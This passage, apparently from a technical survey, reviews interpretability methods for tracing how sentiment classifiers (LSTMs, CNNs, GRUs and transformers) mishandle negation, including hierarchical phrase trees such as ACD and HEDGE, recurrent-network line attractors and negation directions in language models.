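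Hsu and colleagues used the method to find which attention heads are responsible for a model's behaviour on tasks such as working out which person a sentence refers to and completing a program's documentation. The heads it identified largely matched those researchers had found by hand, and it took seconds where an earlier method often took hours. They didn't test it on sentiment, so their results don't show how well it scores a negated phrase.

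In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) carry a separate part for each word through all the layers, then convert these parts into contributions to the prediction. They report that this method was consistently more faithful than gradient-based methods and earlier ways of decomposing the vectors. In *Integrated Directional Gradients*, Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) instead use gradients to score groups of words. They found that their method captured interactions involving negations and conjunctions.

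*DePass* (2025) describes a similar decomposition for large language models and can also divide a prediction among a model's components. The method outperformed earlier attribution methods when the researchers masked parts of Meta's Llama 2, but they used only examples that the model had answered correctly. For a transformer that misreads a negation, SOC currently has the most direct support, because Jin and colleagues tested it on a sentiment classifier and on phrases of every length.

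## Arranging phrases in a tree to find where the prediction goes wrong

A sentence of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ phrases, counting the single words and the sentence itself. "It never fails to engage us" has 21 and a 20-word review has 210, most of them irrelevant to any particular error. A phrase tree shows only some of these phrases, with smaller ones nested inside larger ones. If every phrase longer than one word joins two smaller ones, the tree contains $2n-1$ phrases, or 11 for the six-word sentence and 39 for the 20-word review.

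Six words can form 42 different trees of this kind, so an algorithm has to choose one. The two best-known algorithms are agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds phrases from single words, and HEDGE, which splits the sentence into smaller and smaller pieces.

### Growing phrases from single words

Singh and colleagues introduced ACD together with their version of CD for convolutional networks. It works as follows:

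1. Compute the CD score of every word and put the words in a queue, ranked by importance.
2. Take the highest-ranked groups from the queue and add them to the tree. A percentage sets the cut-off (90 for text), so several groups can enter at once.
3. Extend each group just added by the word directly before or after it. Put these candidates in the queue, ranked by how much the extra word changes the group's score.
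4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers every word. The top row then shows the whole sentence with the model's own output.

For example, suppose the target class is "positive" and the phrase is "not very good", where "not" scores −0.5, "very" 0.1, "good" 1.5, "very good" 2.4 and "not very good" −1.8. Groups are ranked by absolute score, so "good" enters the tree first. Adding "very" changes its score by 0.9, which is more than the 0.5 for "not", so "very good" enters next. Adding "not" then changes the score by −4.2 and completes the tree. The tree shows that "very" strengthened the positive score of "good" and "not" then reversed it.

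The ranking in step 3 doesn't subtract the extra word's own score, so it differs from the interaction $I_{\mathrm{CD}}$. If "warm" scores 2.0, "funny" 1.8 and "warm, funny" 3.8, the two words don't interact, but adding "funny" to "warm" changes the score by 1.8, so the pair can join early. Since words can join early in an ACD tree without interacting, an early join isn't evidence of an interaction, and one has to compute the interaction from the three scores.

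The procedure works with any phrase score, not just CD. Jin and colleagues combined it with their sampling methods for texts that had no ready-made tree. This combination is a sensible option for transformers, because the sampling methods' scores agreed with human ratings much better than CD's did on those models.

### Splitting the sentence

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start from the other end. Their method, HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), needs only the model's outputs:

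1. Start with the whole sentence as a single span.
2. For every span so far, and every place where one could cut it, compute the interaction between the two parts.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans, and repeat from step 2 until only single words remain. This takes $n-1$ cuts.

The interaction is the Shapley interaction index, computed over spans instead of words, with padding replacing any missing text. To save computation, HEDGE varies only the two neighbouring spans and ignores the rest of the sentence. The first cut has no neighbours, so the interaction is the earlier $I(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two parts of the sentence and the probability of the predicted class replaces the logit.

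HEDGE scores a span $s$ by running the model on that span alone. With $\hat{y}$ as the predicted class and $f_y$ as the probability of class $y$, the score is

$$
\psi(s) = f_{\hat{y}}(s) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(s)
$$

If a model calls a review negative but gives one of its phrases an 80% probability of "positive", the phrase scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A score of 0 means that the model gives both labels equal probability. The tree's shape and the scores are calculated separately, so either can be misleading even when the other is sound.

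Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans from the bottom up, but it worked worse than splitting. Their example is "a waste of good performance", which an LSTM correctly called negative. Splitting produced the phrase "waste of good" halfway down the tree, while merging didn't bring "waste" and "good" together until the top. Their explanation is that the bottom row has the most spans, so its interaction scores have the largest errors, and each wrong merger affects all the later ones. This makes sense given HEDGE's shortcut. With 20 separate words, the score for a pair uses two neighbours and leaves out the other 16 words, while the score for the first cut leaves out nothing.

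But HEDGE can't undo an early cut, just as a bottom-up method can't undo an early merger. If it separates a negator from the phrase it governs, no later step can reunite them. The argument for splitting from the top down also depends on how interactions are measured, since two later methods that merge from the bottom up did better than HEDGE in their own papers' tests.

### Why HEDGE can separate "not" from "bad"

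Chen and colleagues describe HEDGE as cutting at the weakest interaction, but the formula selects the lowest value, so it would choose a strongly negative interaction over one of zero. This matters for wrong predictions because the sign of an interaction depends on which class the model predicted. With two classes, an interaction that favours "positive" counts equally strongly against "negative".

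Suppose an invented model weakens "bad" after "not", but not enough. Its probability of "positive" is 0.50 for an empty input, 0.38 for "not", 0.12 for "bad" and 0.30 for "not bad". The interaction for "positive" is 0.30 − 0.38 − 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.30. HEDGE measures the interaction for the predicted class, which is "negative" here, so it uses −0.30 and cuts between "not" and "bad" before it cuts between words that don't interact. It separates the two words near the top of the tree because the model combined them in the right direction, but a reader might take the split to mean that the model never combined them.

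An experiment with known answers confirms the problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, constructed 2,048 logical functions of 11 on/off inputs. In half of them, AND joins the inputs within small groups and OR combines the groups, and in the other half the roles are reversed. The table shows the percentage of the true groups that appeared in each method's trees:

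| Method | AND within groups | OR within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| HEDGE | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Merging by absolute interaction | 61.3 | 61.2 |

Two inputs joined by AND have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while two joined by OR have 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. HEDGE therefore keeps the AND groups together and splits the OR groups. The last row shows that ignoring the sign only partly fixes this, since random trees already contained 28% of the groups. For a misclassified sentence, it's safer to build the HEDGE tree once for each class, or to score the suspected phrase directly, whether or not it appears in the tree.

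### How to read a tree

The search for the error starts with the single words. If the model scores "engage" as negative by itself, the error may have nothing to do with how words combine. The next step is to move up the tree, comparing each phrase's score with its meaning. The join to investigate is the first one where the score departs from the meaning and doesn't recover further up.

Suppose a faulty model produces these scores for "positive":

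| Phrase | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "engage us" | positive | 1.2 |
| "fails to engage us" | negative | −2.3 |
| "never fails to engage us" | positive | −2.6 |
| "it never fails to engage us" | positive | −2.5 |

The scores match the meaning until "never" is added. If "never" alone scores −0.4, its interaction with the rest is −2.6 + 0.4 + 2.3 = 0.1, which is close to zero, so the model is missing the interaction. If the combined phrase had scored −3.9, the interaction would have been −1.2, which has the wrong sign. If the phrase had scored +1.0 inside a longer review that the model still called negative, the error would be higher in the tree, where a stronger phrase outweighed it.

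The condition that the score doesn't recover is needed because fragments can be misleading. The earlier invented model scored "never fails to engage us" correctly, but it gave "never fails" a score of −1.4 when "engage" was missing. A tree that joined "never" and "fails" first would show a departure there, but the score would recover once "engage" was added, and the final prediction would be right.

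HEDGE's scores need two adjustments. They count evidence for the predicted class, so in a misclassified sentence a positive number supports the wrong answer. They also can't be subtracted to find an interaction, because they are differences between probabilities and can't exceed 1. With two classes, one can convert a score $s$ into a difference between logits:

$$
z = \ln\frac{1+s}{1-s}
$$

For example, scores of 0.9 and −0.6 become 2.94 and −1.39, which sum to 1.55. This converts back to a score of about 0.65. If the model has no bias towards either class on an empty input, a combined phrase that scores 0.65 shows no interaction, even though the original scores add up to only 0.3.

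A negator's own score can be close to zero even when it strongly affects the phrase around it. In *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to trees of sentiment scores because "not" is neutral by itself and its function is to reverse the sentiment of other words. They trained a classifier that labels each phrase with its role, such as "negator", and combines the labels using 62 rules. The resulting tree explains only that classifier's predictions, so it can't diagnose an existing LSTM. In an ordinary phrase tree, the effect of "not" appears only as a change in a phrase's score when "not" is added to it.

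### Published errors: "ensemble cast", "not a bad" and "never fails"

Singh and colleagues used ACD to examine a negative review that their LSTM, which was 86.2% accurate on SST, had classified as positive. In the tree, the model correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, so the negator "n't" wasn't the problem. The error appeared only when the two phrases were joined and the model scored the combination as positive.

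Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a positive interaction between the phrases. That interaction would have the wrong sign, since the second phrase means that even a great cast couldn't rescue the film. But the tree also fits a simpler explanation, in which one strong phrase outweighed the rest. If the first phrase scored 2.5 and the second −1.0, the total would be positive without any interaction. The published tree shows the scores as shades of colour, which aren't precise enough to tell which explanation is right. An unwanted interaction and an exaggerated score for "great" would need different fixes.

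BERT correctly classified a positive review containing the phrase "not a bad", while an LSTM classified it as negative. After the first cut, "not a bad" appeared as a phrase in BERT's HEDGE tree but not in the LSTM's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the LSTM missed the interaction between "not" and "bad" and based its prediction on the negative word "bad".

This matches the missing-interaction pattern and agrees with other researchers' findings on an LSTM and a small CNN that misread negated negative words. But the shapes of the two trees are weak evidence for that pattern. If the interaction between "not" and "bad" pushes toward "positive", HEDGE would keep the words together for BERT, which predicted "positive", and split them early for the LSTM, which predicted "negative". The trees could therefore differ in this way even if both models combined the words in the right direction and the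 LSTM just did so too weakly. Running the LSTM on "not a bad", "not" and "a bad" separately would show how large the interaction was.

The appendix to the HEDGE paper has a similar pair of trees for a positive review containing "never fails". BERT again classified the review correctly and the LSTM did not. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the interaction between "never" and "fails", which BERT captured and the LSTM missed. The LSTM of Arras and colleagues, which was trained separately, made the same kind of error on "it never fails to engage us", so the error is less likely to be an accident of training. But the tree for "never fails" has the same weakness as the one for "not a bad", so it doesn't show whether the interaction was absent or too weak.

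### "Bravura exercise in emptiness"

In the remaining case, two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. An LSTM classified a negative review containing "bravura exercise in emptiness" as positive, and Chen and colleagues explained the prediction with both HEDGE and ACD. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, but scored the combination of "bravura exercise" and "in emptiness" as positive. ACD scored "bravura" as negative and "emptiness" as positive.

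Chen and colleagues call the ACD scores incorrect and say that ACD missed the interaction, because the scores contradict what the words mean. That makes HEDGE's explanation more plausible but not more faithful, because the LSTM had just misread the sentence and may well have learned something odd about these words. "Bravura" is rare enough in reviews that a model could easily get it wrong.

The two methods also measure different things. HEDGE's score for "emptiness" is the LSTM's output when that word is its only input, so the score is correct by definition as a description of that output. ACD's score is the part of the whole sentence's output that CD assigns to "emptiness". CD is supposed to exclude the influence of the other words from this part, but it doesn't fully do so.

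The ACD scores may be unreliable. Jin and colleagues compared several methods' word scores for an LSTM trained on SST with the coefficients of a linear model. The correlation was 0.68 when they fed each word to the LSTM on its own, 0.62 for CD with its original rules and only 0.25 with the newer rules of Singh and colleagues. Reversed polarities may be common with the newer rules, though agreement with a linear model's coefficients is more a test of whether scores are plausible than of whether they are faithful to the LSTM.

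Scores for isolated words can fail just as badly. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM with reversed labels for isolated words, and the correlation for words fed to it alone was −0.38. HEDGE's scoring method would have given many words in that model the wrong polarity, judged by how they affected its predictions for sentences.

To settle the disagreement, one would replace "emptiness" with a neutral word and see whether the logit for "positive" rises or falls, first in this sentence and then in many others. An increase means that "emptiness" had been lowering the logit. The likely outcomes have different implications:

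| Effect of "emptiness" elsewhere | Effect in this sentence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the logit | Lowers it | ACD has the polarity wrong, and "bravura exercise" probably outweighed "in emptiness" |
| Lowers the logit | Raises it | The interaction has the wrong sign, and CD may have included part of it in the word's score |
| Raises the logit | Raises it | The LSTM treats the word as positive in sentences, and HEDGE's score describes only the isolated word |

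The same replacement test would also need to be run on "bravura". Before any of this, it's worth checking that the top row of the ACD tree agrees with the prediction, because computing scores for the wrong target class would also reverse the scores of both words.

Chen and colleagues interpret their tree to mean that "bravura exercise" flipped the polarity of "in emptiness". A positive score for the combined phrase isn't enough to show this. If "bravura exercise" had a logit of 2.0 and "in emptiness" one of −1.2, a combined logit of 0.8 would just be their sum, with the positive phrase outweighing the negative one but not flipping it. A combined logit of 1.9 would mean that "in emptiness" had lost nearly all its negative effect.

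### Phrases that grammar and word order exclude

ACD and HEDGE both consider only runs of adjacent words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) that this restriction can hide what a transformer does, because attention relates all the words to one another at once. In one example, a positive sentence describes a band whose "courage in the face of official repression is inspiring". The restriction prevents the tree from grouping "courage" with "is inspiring" until it reaches the whole sentence, whereas an unrestricted tree can join them directly. The same problem arises when a negator in one clause affects a word in another, as in "I don't think it's too bad".

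Their method merges whichever two groups $c_i$ and $c_j$ most affect each other's scores:

$$
\phi_{ij} = \big|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\big| + \big|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\big|
$$

Here $A$ is any method for scoring a group, and $A^{-c_j}(c_i)$ is the score of $c_i$ with $c_j$ removed. The absolute values keep the method from discarding an interaction because of its sign. Ju and colleagues ran a test on BERT in which they removed the highest-scoring words, and got better results without the restriction than with it.

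Zhang and colleagues found less reason to look beyond neighbours in BERT. They checked whether any non-adjacent pair of groups interacted more strongly than the adjacent pair their method merged. During the first five mergers, this happened in at most 3% of BERT's trees, but in 6% to 19% of the LSTM's. So restricting mergers to adjacent groups may matter more for the LSTM, despite Ju and colleagues' argument about attention. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because an interaction can be useful to show without being the strongest in the sentence.

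Speed is the main obstacle to dropping the restriction, since the number of possible groups grows quickly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, build such trees about six times faster than one version of Ju and colleagues' method. They choose which words to join based partly on the words' effect on the prediction and partly on distances that reflect meaning and grammar. Using these distances probably makes the trees easier to read, but the trees can then show grammatical structure that the classifier ignores, which is a drawback when trying to explain the classifier's mistake.

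One can also take the whole tree from a parser, as Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, do. They run the model on each phrase in the parse tree and look for word scores $\psi_i$ whose sums come as close as possible to the phrase scores $v(S)$:

$$
\min_{\psi} \sum_{S} \Big[ v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i \Big]^2
$$

The interaction at a phrase is the total change in the word scores when the calculation includes that phrase. In model A, "not" and "bad" score −0.5 and −2.0 separately. Including "not bad", which scores +1.0, raises the best-fitting word scores by 1.17 each, to 0.67 and −0.83, so the interaction is 2.33. In model B, the interaction is only 0.13. When Chen and Jordan applied the method to BERT, the strongest interaction in one review was between "funny" and "but perilously slight", so the model had responded to the contrast.

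A parser's tree is useful because its phrases usually match the ones SST's raters labelled, whereas a phrase such as "waste of good" has no human rating. But a network needn't combine words in grammatical order. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the trees they extracted from models trained on SST matched a parser's trees, on a scale from 0 to 100. The LSTM scored 29, BERT 18 and the CNN 12, while random trees scored 16. A tree that added one word at a time from right to left scored 47. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the extraction, but one still can't assume that a parser's tree shows the order in which a classifier combines words. For a suspected negation error, one can use the parser's tree to choose the phrases that ought to matter and an extracted tree to look for unexpected combinations.

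### From single examples to many errors

The four published cases are selected examples. Chen and colleagues call the two in their main text typical but don't explain how they chose them. Singh and colleagues took their additional examples from short sentences for which their LSTM's predictions differed most from those of a copy with a quarter of its weights scrambled. Such sentences are useful for comparing two models but don't represent a model's ordinary errors.

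The later studies cover many sentences, but they average over whole datasets or test the methods on artificial functions. None of them sorts a classifier's errors by where in the tree phrases join to produce them, so it is still unknown how often the cause is a missing interaction rather than an interaction with the wrong sign or a phrase that is too strong.

Such a count would need only four numbers, not a complete tree, for each error in which a negator governs a negative phrase: the scores of the negator, the phrase and the two together, and the prediction for the full sentence. These are enough to assign most errors to one of the three patterns. The same numbers for correctly classified sentences would show how large the interaction normally has to be.

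## Tracing the error to the workings of the network

A phrase tree can show that a prediction went wrong when "never" joined "fails to engage us", but not what inside the network caused the error. The possible causes depend on the network's design. A recurrent network has to retain the negator's effect until it reaches the word that the negator governs. A convolutional network has to fit both words into one window, and a transformer has to carry the negation from one position to another through its attention layers.

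### How a recurrent network stores sentiment

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, which they had trained on Yelp reviews. They treated the network as a rule $F$ that turns the previous state and the current word into the next state:

$$
h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad z = w^\top h_T + b
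$$

With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the network predicts "positive" when it is above 0.

Some states hardly change when the network receives an empty input, so that $h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$. In the trained GRU, these states form a line, called a line attractor, and the current state's position along it records the sentiment so far. "Awesome" moves the state towards the positive end and "awful" towards the negative end. The state then stays roughly where it is until the next opinion word.

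A network that did only this would be adding up word scores. To measure what else the GRU did, the researchers shuffled the words of the test reviews. Accuracy fell by about 4 points, to near the 93.57% of a model based on word counts. Word order therefore decides only a few reviews in a hundred, but these include those that depend on a negator.

"Not" and "extremely" don't move the state along the line as opinion words do. They push it off the line, into a region where the network responds differently to the next word. The researchers measured this with the input Jacobian, the table of slopes that shows how much each number in the next state changes when the input changes. A word's effect on later words is the difference between the Jacobian after that word and the Jacobian on the line:

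$$
\Delta J = \left.\frac{dF}{dx}\right|_{(h^{\mathrm{mod}},\,0)} - \left.\frac{dF}{dx}\right|_{(h^*,\,0)}, \qquad h^{\mathrm{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\mathrm{mod}})
$$

They computed the size of $\Delta J$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for the 10,000 most common words. Most words barely changed the Jacobian, but a few changed it a lot. Those above a cut-off of 0.1 included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The method doesn't need a list of negators, so it can reveal modifiers that nobody would have thought to check.

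The size of $\Delta J$ doesn't show whether a word weakens or strengthens the words after it. For that, the researchers computed what they call a barcode:

$$
\mathrm{barcode}^{\mathrm{mod}}(x) = w^\top \Delta J\, x
$$

A modifier's barcode is a list of 200 numbers, one for each of 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. Each number is the change in what the word adds to the logit when it follows the modifier. For "the", all the numbers are close to zero. "Extremely" makes positive words more positive and negative words more negative, and "not" does the reverse.

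This GRU had therefore learned that "not" makes negative words less negative, unlike the LSTM of Arras and colleagues, which classified nearly every negated negative word as negative. But a barcode value, like an interaction, can have the right sign and still be too small to reverse a word's sentiment.

Two directions account for 96.2% of the variation in where modifiers push the state. Negators lie on one side of the plane they span and intensifiers on the other. To test whether the network needs these directions, the researchers removed, after every word, the part of the state in the modifier subspace. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. An LSTM behaved much like the GRU. A plain recurrent network without gates had no clear modifier directions and barely responded to "not".

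### Errors that this mechanism predicts

After a modifier, the state drifts back to the line over 5 to 10 words. The average time constants in the two directions are 2.6 and 4.3 words, so about 37% of the push remains after 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't use their analysis to explain individual wrong predictions, so the errors described here are inferences from the mechanism.

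One is that a negator should fail when its target is too far away. Suppose that in model A, whose interaction of 3.5 made "not bad" positive, this interaction fades with a time constant of 4.3 words and the words in between have no effect of their own. "Not" and "bad" score −0.5 and −2.0 separately, so the logit would be:

| Words between "not" and "bad" | Interaction left | Logit |
|---|---|---|
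| 0 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

Two words between the negator and the sentiment word are enough to change the prediction, because the interaction was only slightly larger than it needed to be. Real errors don't seem to depend heavily on distance, though. Barnes and colleagues found that the average distance between negator and sentiment word was almost the same in correctly and wrongly classified sentences. The errors they studied were only those that four different classifiers all made, so a recurrent network may still make other errors because of distance, but distance is unlikely to be the usual explanation.

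It seems more likely that the push is too weak from the start. The training data may contain too few examples of a negator for the network to learn a strong push, or the word that follows may be so negative that an ordinary push can't outweigh it. In either case, the interaction has the right sign but is too small. This fits what Arras and colleagues suspected, that "fails" overshadowed "never".

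"Never fails to engage us" poses a further problem, because "fails" is both a negative word and a negator. "Never" has to make "fails" less negative and also stop it from reversing "engage". If the effects of the two negators add up, the state is even further on the negators' side of the plane when the network reads "engage", and the network can be expected to treat the word as more strongly negated, not less. The researchers didn't test this. They first developed their method on networks trained on an invented language, in which a negator reversed the next four words, and they kept negators more than four words apart.

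One can check these possibilities in a trained network by computing the barcode at its state just before the misread word. A small value right after the negator indicates that the negator pushed the state only weakly, while a value that starts large but shrinks before the target word indicates that the target is too far from the negator. The analysis covers networks that read in one direction, so a bidirectional LSTM like that of Arras and colleagues would need the same analysis for the backward pass.

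The network also gives extra weight to the first words of a review, because the GRU's starting state acts like an intensifier. The last words get extra weight too, because an opinion word has a large immediate effect that settles to a lower level over about 50 words, and the review ends before this can happen. A strong phrase at either end could therefore outweigh a correctly handled negation in the middle. Such errors are probably rare, since the two effects help more often than they hurt. Removing the extra weight at the start reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68 (0.17%), and removing it at the end reduced the number by 20.

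To see whether they had found the main mechanism, the researchers added it to the word-count model. In simplified form, the new model is

$$
z = b + \sum_t \big(\beta_t + a(t)\,\beta'_t\big), \qquad a(t) = \sum_m \alpha_m\, e^{-s_m/\tau_m}
$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the usual weight of the $t$-th word, and $\beta'_t$ is an extra weight that applies only after a modifier. Each modifier $m$ appeared $s_m$ words earlier and has a strength $\alpha_m$ and a time constant $\tau_m$. The full version has 400 modifiers and three sets of extra weights.

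| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 93.57% |
| Modifiers that scale the usual weights | 94.76% |
| Modifiers with extra weights | 95.40% |
| Also with extra weight at the start and end | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The best simple model recovers 91% of the GRU's advantage over word counts. On IMDB, where the LSTM was the best recurrent network, it recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage, so the mechanism explains less of that network's behavior. The gain from the extra weights also agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that negation doesn't follow one rule for all words. A modifier that can only scale a word's usual weight has to change every word's weight by the same proportion.

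### Filters that detect groups of words

A convolutional network has no running state that a negator could push. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined what its filters respond to instead, using small CNNs trained on reviews of movies, electronics and businesses. A filter's score for a window is a sum with one term, or slot score, for each position:

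$$
w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} = \sum_{k=1}^{h} w^{(k)} \cdot x_{i+k-1}
$$

Max pooling picks each filter's highest-scoring window, even if nothing in the review resembles what the filter normally responds to, as when a filter for complaints is applied to a review full of praise. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold below which a filter's score doesn't matter. They noted which class each filter mainly supports and found the lowest score above which the network predicted that class at least 75% of the time. Setting all lower scores to zero removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy on the movie reviews rose slightly.

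When tracing an error, it makes sense to ignore windows below the threshold. Otherwise the explanation may attribute the error to a phrase that did not cause it and was only a filter's best match.

Filters also respond negatively to some words. These are the slot scores from one filter of the network trained on electronics reviews:

| Window | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
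| "is surprisingly good" | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| "is not good" | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| "am very satisfied" | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| "not very satisfied" | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

"Good" scores 2.80 with or without "not", but "not" brings the window's total below the filter's threshold. Jacovi and colleagues call such a window a negative ngram (an ngram is a run of $n$ words).

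This mechanism removes evidence for one class without adding any for the other. That may be enough for "not good", because once the praise filter stops responding, any complaint in the review can decide the prediction. But if "not" suppresses a complaint filter, "not bad" becomes neutral at best, and the network needs another filter that responds to the phrase as praise.

A filter can also learn only part of a phrase. One filter that supported "positive" in the Yelp network gave high scores to "go wrong". Yelp reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong", so the filter didn't need to detect the negator. It would probably also activate on "things go wrong as soon as you sit down", although the researchers didn't test such a sentence.

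### When the window is too short

An invented CNN shows how a short window can cause an error. It has three filters, each three words wide and followed by a rectifier:

- The complaint filter gives 3.0 to "dull" in its last slot and −3.5 to "never" in any earlier slot.
- The double-negative filter gives 1.5 to "dull" in its last slot and 1.5 to "never" in any earlier slot, with a bias of −1.5.
- The praise filter gives 1.0 to "well acted".

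The logit for "positive" is the praise score plus the double-negative score minus the complaint score.

| Text | Window | Complaint | Double negative | Praise | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "well acted and never dull" | 3 words | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +2.5 |
| "well acted and never for a moment dull" | 3 words | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| "well acted and never for a moment dull" | 5 words | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +2.5 |

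In the first row, the window "and never dull" scores 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 on the complaint filter, so the filter doesn't activate. In the second row, no three-word window contains both "never" and "dull". The window "a moment dull" scores the full 3.0, and max pooling keeps this score and drops those of the windows that contain "never", so the prediction depends on one strong phrase. Removing "never" from the second text wouldn't change the logit, so the interaction between "never" and "dull" is exactly 0.

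The filters in the last row are five words wide and score "never" the same way in all four earlier slots. A real network would have to learn each of these slot scores separately, from reviews in which "never" appears at that distance. The complaint filter must also give no score to "dull" in its earlier slots. If "dull" scored 3.0 in the first slot as well, the window starting with "dull" would still score 3.0 even though it leaves out "never".

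### Why a wider window may not be enough

Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, trained CNNs with windows ranging from one word to the whole sentence on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, with the words either in normal order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced accuracy only slightly, and the difference shrank as the window grew, disappearing when the window covered the whole sentence. A network with a seven-word window and the correct word order did about as well as one with a one-word window and shuffled words. A small average loss is unsurprising because few reviews depend on word order, but wider windows should have made order more useful.

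They also replaced max pooling with a step that keeps only the second-highest score, or only the third-highest, and so on. Accuracy went up and down without a clear pattern, and they conclude that a higher score doesn't mean a more relevant window. This seems to contradict the thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues. But Madasu and Rao probably trained a new network for each version, in which case the filters could have adapted to the new rule. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the highest scores matter in a network trained with max pooling.

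The small CNN of Janizek and colleagues misread "this movie was not bad" even though its filters were wide enough for the phrase. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, offer a possible reason, based on how networks learn. They analysed networks with infinitely many hidden units, for which the mathematics is simpler. During training, the score $s'$ of a piece of text $x'$ changes at the rate

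$$
\dot{s}' = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(x,y)} g\big(-y\,s^{(x)}\big)\; y\; \Theta(x', x)
$$

The sum runs over the $m$ training texts $x$, whose labels $y$ are +1 or −1. Because $g$ is the sigmoid, texts that the network already classifies confidently have little influence. $\Theta(x', x)$ measures how much learning from $x$ changes the score of $x'$. For a CNN, it depends mainly on how many words the two texts' windows share, if the final layer's starting weights are large enough. Each window's score then grows roughly as a sum of its words' scores, and each word's score reflects how often the word appears in positive and negative texts.

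In the SST data that Sun and colleagues used, "not" appears 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones, so it gets a negative score. Adding this score to that of a positive adjective makes the phrase less positive, which looks like correct negation, but adding it to that of a negative adjective makes the phrase even more negative. Their trained CNN did both, although it had only 64 hidden units and the training data included labelled phrases. A small single-layer transformer behaved the same way.

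Another test used 65 SST phrases beginning with "not", "never" or "hardly", 17 positive and 48 negative. A simple self-attention model, not the CNN, scored each phrase with and without the negator. The negator lowered the score in every case, including the 17 positive phrases, where it should have raised it.

"Not bad" can therefore score lower than "bad" even if the interaction doesn't have the wrong sign. If "not" lowers the score by no more than its own negative score accounts for, the interaction is merely missing, as in model B.

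The finding applies less directly to CNNs like Kim's, which keep only the highest-scoring window, because the CNN of Sun and colleagues adds up all its windows. Max pooling and thresholds can create interactions even when the slot scores within a window add up, as the invented filters for "never dull" show. But the network still has to learn such filters from its training data, and the imbalance in how often "not" appears with each label makes them harder to learn.

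Models that multiply the vectors of neighbouring words did better. Sun and colleagues tested one, and it made negative adjectives less negative after "not". Its accuracy on SST was higher than the CNN's with phrase labels (81.3% versus 79.2%) but lower without them (77.8% versus 81.0%). Multiplication may therefore help only if the training data contain enough labelled short phrases. The gates of an LSTM also multiply, which may be why the LSTM of Murdoch and colleagues could learn positive interactions for "not bad".

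### Negation inside language models

Language models store sentiment in a way that resembles the line in a recurrent network. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Removing this direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying SST reviews.

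In their example "You never fail", the vector for "fail" starts on the negative side in the first layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, and ends up on the positive side. Across 27 negated examples, between 78% and 100% of the negated words switched sides by the tenth layer, depending on how the researchers estimated the direction. They also found individual neurons that respond to negated words, including one for "hesitate" after a negator and one for "but" after "not bad". To trace the "hesitate" neuron, they compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". An attention head in an early layer connected "hesitate" to the preceding word in the first sentence but not in the second.

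The switch takes several layers, so it could fail partway. Tigges and colleagues didn't study failures, however. Two studies from 2026 did, but they used factual questions and other tasks instead of sentiment.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the correct answer for 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation. Adding "not" moved their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make them prefer the correct answer.

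They traced the steps in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates, and middle layers then send a representation of the negated phrase to the position where the model produces its answer. For "not gas", this representation favours "solid". They call this construction and found signs of it in more than 80% of the examples. In more than 30%, they found signs of suppression, in which the model lowers the scores of words related to "gas". Both percentages rest on a lenient criterion, because one related word among the top ten in any of several layers was enough for an example to count.

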